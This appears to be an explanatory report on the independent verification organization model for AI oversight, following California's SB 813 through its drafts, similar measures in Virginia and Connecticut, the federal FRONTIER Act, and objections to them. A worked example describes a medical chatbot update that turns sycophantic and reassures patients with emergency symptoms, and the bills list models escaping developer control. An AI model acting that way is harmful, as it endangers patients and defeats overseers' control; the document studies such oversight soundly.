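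Fathom held the view about institutions before the guests arrived. In *Mind the Gap*, an article dated 3 February, the second day of the meeting, Fathom says it had argued in January that the institutions needed for the transition to AI did not yet exist. It had also called for AI governance beyond government in an essay that mentions only the first Ashby meeting. On 10 February, weeks before the brief, Fathom published an article presenting Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model as a reason for independent verification, according to its *Insights* page. Guests at the workshops did hear about such ideas, since Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026) recorded a *Scaling Laws* podcast there on new models of AI regulation. But none of the four exercises, as Fathom describes them, ended with a call for IVOs, and the rating body for children came closest.

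The conclusion about early choices also predates the meeting. Fathom says in "The Paradoxes of Urgency" that it created Ashby because it believed decisions made now would determine the future with AI. Its recommendation to fund public benefits continues a theme from 2025, when Essig's group discussed problems that markets do not solve. Legal protection for researchers who test AI systems may have come up in 2026, but Fathom describes no session on it.

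The recommendation to put fraud and child safety first has a clear source, since each had a workshop. The claim that deployment stalls without verification has less support. The workforce panel blamed disappointing results on poor management of change, and Zilberman describes adoption as uneven but accelerating. Fathom chose fraud and child safety because both parties agree on them and people are already being harmed. Those are good reasons to act quickly, but they do not establish which problems need the greatest collective effort, which is the question Fathom set. Fathom does not rank the problems, and it reports the least agreement on the loss of work, the problem it calls most unsettling.

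The recommendation on work, a safety net that grows with technological change, follows closely from the sessions. Participants could not agree on how fast jobs would disappear, and this policy would not require them to agree. One version might extend unemployment benefits automatically as more people lost their jobs. Fathom does not say what would trigger the extra support or who would pay for it.

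Fathom says that faith leaders, teachers and healthcare providers raised the question of what AI should be for. The jobs exercise ended with the same question. Zilberman independently supports this, reporting a shared theme that AI does most good when it helps human judgment and learning instead of just automating tasks. Zilberman connects this theme to climate, food and health, which Fathom's brief largely leaves out. Fathom wants to measure whether AI improves people's lives but does not propose a measure. Researchers could survey people about loneliness or control over their work, but it would be hard to separate AI's effect on the answers from that of other changes over the same period.

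## Independent verification organizations: the proposal Fathom links to the workshops

Of Fathom's proposals, the one for independent verification organizations (IVOs) has come closest to changing how governments oversee AI. On its event page, Fathom lists "launching and advancing" the IVO model among the tangible outcomes of the 2025 meeting. It says the work of Gillian Hadfield, Dean Ball and other "Ashby alumni" inspired the model.

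The central idea is older than the workshops. Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic and attended in 2025, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in a 2019 paper and returned to the subject in 2023. In their scheme, government decides what results it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and requires each company to buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice.

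Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, had been writing about a looser arrangement called private governance. On 27 January 2025, 18 days after the first meeting ended, Fathom (2025) named Ball as one of its first fellows. Fathom defined private governance as standards devised outside government "but with essential oversight", said the fellowship built on the success of the workshops, and referred readers to Ball's newsletter for work already under way.

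State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 on 21 February 2025 as a bill that would have required occupational therapists to keep patient records for ten years instead of seven. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025) shows that text on AI replaced those provisions on 26 March, eleven weeks after the workshops. California legislators often reuse bills this way after the deadline for introducing new ones.

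These dates fit the claim that the meeting advanced the model, since Fathom had recruited one of the people it credits within three weeks and was sponsoring a bill within eleven. They give less support to the claim that the meeting launched the model, because Hadfield and Clark had published the main idea five years earlier. The bill's opening findings also cite opinion research in which the public wants government to help set guardrails but doubts that it can do so alone. That closely matches Fathom's July 2024 poll, so part of the case for the bill was ready six months before the Middleburg meeting. Fathom might have sponsored much the same bill without the meeting. Dated drafts from before and after January 2025 would be better evidence of what the guests changed.

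### How verification would work

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that gives medical advice. The state sets the outcome it wants, which is that such chatbots send people with emergency symptoms to emergency care, but does not say how to test for it. Several private bodies apply to become verifiers, each with its own methods, and the state approves those it considers competent and independent. The company then chooses an approved verifier and volunteers for an assessment.

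The verifier writes 1,000 conversations, and 200 of them involve a hidden emergency, such as a heart attack that the patient describes as indigestion. The chatbot recognises 170 of these, but the verifier's pass mark is 195. The company retrains the chatbot, and it recognises 197 in a new set. The company may now display the verifier's mark of approval, and a hospital choosing between two chatbots may prefer the one that has it.

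Six months later, an update makes the chatbot more agreeable, and it starts to reassure patients who say they would rather not go to hospital. The verifier notices this in a monthly sample of conversations and withdraws its mark until the company fixes the fault. The state supervises the verifier and can end its approval if chatbots it has passed keep harming patients.

The main attraction of IVOs is speed, because a verifier can replace an outdated test in weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a law. In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom compares IVOs to the private boards that write accounting standards and to the LEED scheme for certifying green buildings. But an accounting board can draw on long experience of what honest accounts look like, whereas the tests for AI are still new. The state also needs enough expertise to tell a good verifier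 from a bad one. This takes less work than testing every product, but several groups doubted that California's attorney general, whom the first version of the bill put in charge, had the staff or technical knowledge to do it.

A company might also gain protection in court. Suppose a patient with chest pain stays home on the chatbot's advice, suffers permanent heart damage and sues. The protection that the verifier's approval would give the company in that lawsuit changed several times as SB 813 went through the legislature.

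### SB 813 from first draft to law

| Version | Who approves verifiers | Effect of verification in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Attorney General | Complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | Attorney General | Court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, but the injured person can challenge this |
| 5 January 2026 | New state commission | No defence or presumption among the listed provisions |
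| July 2026, with committee amendments | State agency, using a new commission's criteria | Audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |
| 9 September 2026, signed | Government Operations Agency | Audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

The March 2025 bill called the verifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Each had to submit a plan for auditing AI models and for reducing dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. The attorney general could approve or reject the plan but not modify it. Certification gave a company an affirmative defence. The patient with heart damage would lose even after proving that the company had read and ignored dozens of complaints about chest pain, unless the misconduct was intentional. The defence also covered businesses that used a certified product, such as a hospital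 that offered the chatbot to its patients.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this near total immunity. In its example, a company notices serious faults in its certified self-driving vehicles but sends them onto public streets anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer. McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that contrary evidence could overcome, and to limit that protection to developers. The patient could then have used the ignored complaints against the chatbot's developer, and the hospital would have lost its protection.

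The committee passed the amended bill 10 to 0, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it back on 23 May 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*. The bill returned in January 2026 in a version that renamed the verifiers IVOs and had a state commission approve them. The Senate passed that version 31 to 7.

By July, the bill had two levels of standards, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains. Ordinary auditors would check whether an AI system met the state's legal minimum, and IVOs would judge whether it went substantially beyond that. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field to set standards for all of them. The final law does not include the commission or the two levels of standards.

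The text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires nothing of AI developers on that date or later, and states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The duties fall on the Government Operations Agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to:

- write the application requirements and the criteria for becoming an IVO
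- set procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its approval, for example over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity
- publish the criteria, with a notice that the state is not endorsing any AI system

The agency must also convene working groups and report their findings to the legislature. Starting at least 12 months after its approval, each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarises its methods and describes relevant changes in its funding. If the agency approves the first IVO early in 2028, that IVO's first report will not be due until 2029.

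The law therefore regulates the verifiers but omits much of the rest of the mechanism. It sets no safety level that a medical chatbot must meet and creates no certificate for an IVO to award or withdraw. The clause about lawsuits probably changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards.

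A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the framework would help businesses find assessors and was a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. The group's president was announced as a speaker at the 2026 workshops.

### Virginia, Connecticut and Congress

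The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* required that commission to study whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider whether anyone can measure AI's risks well enough for verification to work, what it would cost, and whether the state should license verifiers. Fathom (2026) welcomed the act as the first state legislation to advance its framework, although the commission could conclude that the framework is a bad idea.

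Connecticut's legislature went further in HB 5222, which became Public Act 26-100. The act requires the Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot programme, according to UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026). The department may approve up to five verifiers, and a University of Connecticut institute must evaluate the results (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom adds that participation is voluntary for developers, who can use a pass as evidence in private lawsuits. The pilot is closer than California's law to the medical chatbot example, because verifiers will assess products against the state's safety goals. It could also produce the first evidence of whether companies volunteer. With at most five verifiers, though, the numbers may be too small to show whether verified products do less harm.

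The federal FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's original scheme than any of these state measures are, because it would make verification compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by early September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its IVO requirement only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions against catastrophe were adequate. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously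 injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, if an AI model contributed to it in certain ways, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

An IVO that found an imminent danger of this kind would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to stop developing or using the model. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on new findings, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to undergo audits or report on catastrophic risks. SB 813 would probably survive, since it imposes no duties on developers, but a later California law requiring verification of the most powerful models might not.

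### Objections and replies

In the *Scaling Laws* episode that Frazier and colleagues recorded at the 2026 workshops, Hadfield and Freedman discussed several criticisms of the model. They covered the fear of a "race to the bottom", the limits of voluntary rules against catastrophic risks, and the relation between private oversight and liability.

The race to the bottom would begin if developers chose the most lenient verifier. The medical chatbot that recognised 170 out of 200 emergencies would have passed at once with a rival verifier whose pass mark was 160. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in its analysis that verifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards, and that the worst penalty they faced was losing their approval.

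Freedman answers in a July 2026 statement (Fathom, 2026) that verifiers must be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The FRONTIER Act would enforce this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had assessed turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The rule should work best for harms that are common enough to count. Hospitals would soon notice if a chatbot missed heart attacks, but a verifier with weak tests for biological weapons could go years before a disaster exposed them.

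Verifiers may also depend for their income on the companies they assess. SB 813 lets an IVO charge a developer market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing, but a company that fails can still hire a different verifier the following year. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggests paying evaluators from government money or a pooled fund. That would be a stronger safeguard if the companies paying into the pool did not also choose the evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own verifiers, but congressional auditors would report each year on the verifiers' independence.

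Fathom had its own interest in the first version of SB 813. In 2025 it told the Senate committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as verifiers. A coalition of three advocacy groups doubted whether any organisation other than Fathom could qualify. Fathom refuses donations from AI companies, but that would not rule out charging them fees to certify their products.

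The industry groups TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce had the opposite worry, that keeping companies out of the verifiers would produce standards that did not work in practice. California's final law requires the working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

A voluntary scheme is weakest against catastrophic risks, because the most reckless developers are the least likely to volunteer. Participants in the 2026 workshop on children's safety doubted that any outside body could foresee the most dangerous interactions with a chatbot, and a kind of disaster that has never happened is even harder to foresee. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers of frontier models to hire outside auditors every year.

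Supporters of IVOs can reply that the model does not have to be voluntary, and the FRONTIER Act shows how a government could require it. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, since both AI and the best ways of testing it will change. The foundation has received a grant from Fathom, so King's endorsement is not wholly independent. The argument, though limited, is still sound, because a law that named particular tests in 2024 would have been out of date by 2026.

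Even if verification were compulsory, its effectiveness would depend on what verifiers had to look for. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who expected AI to cure several major diseases could accept a substantial chance of disaster. The power to stop a model also applies only when a catastrophe is imminent, which a verifier might not recognise. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

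Liability protection drew the angriest opposition. The coalition of advocacy groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger aircraft. Under the first version of SB 813, the drone's developer would have owed the victims nothing if a private body had certified the system. The Consumer Attorneys argued that companies could already cite their compliance with good standards in court as evidence that they had been careful, so the protection would have mattered most when the standards were poor.

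The argument for the shield was that companies need a reward for joining a voluntary scheme. According to the bill's findings, a lower risk of lawsuits would encourage investment and persuade companies to adopt best practices. The Senate committee thought that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward. California has in effect adopted the committee's view. By January 2026 the bill no longer listed a shield, and TechNet complained that month that it lacked "clear incentives".

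The FRONTIER Act would compel developers to take part, so it does not need to reward them, but it would protect the verifiers. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, because one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would risk only its licence, the same weak penalty that the Senate committee criticised in California.
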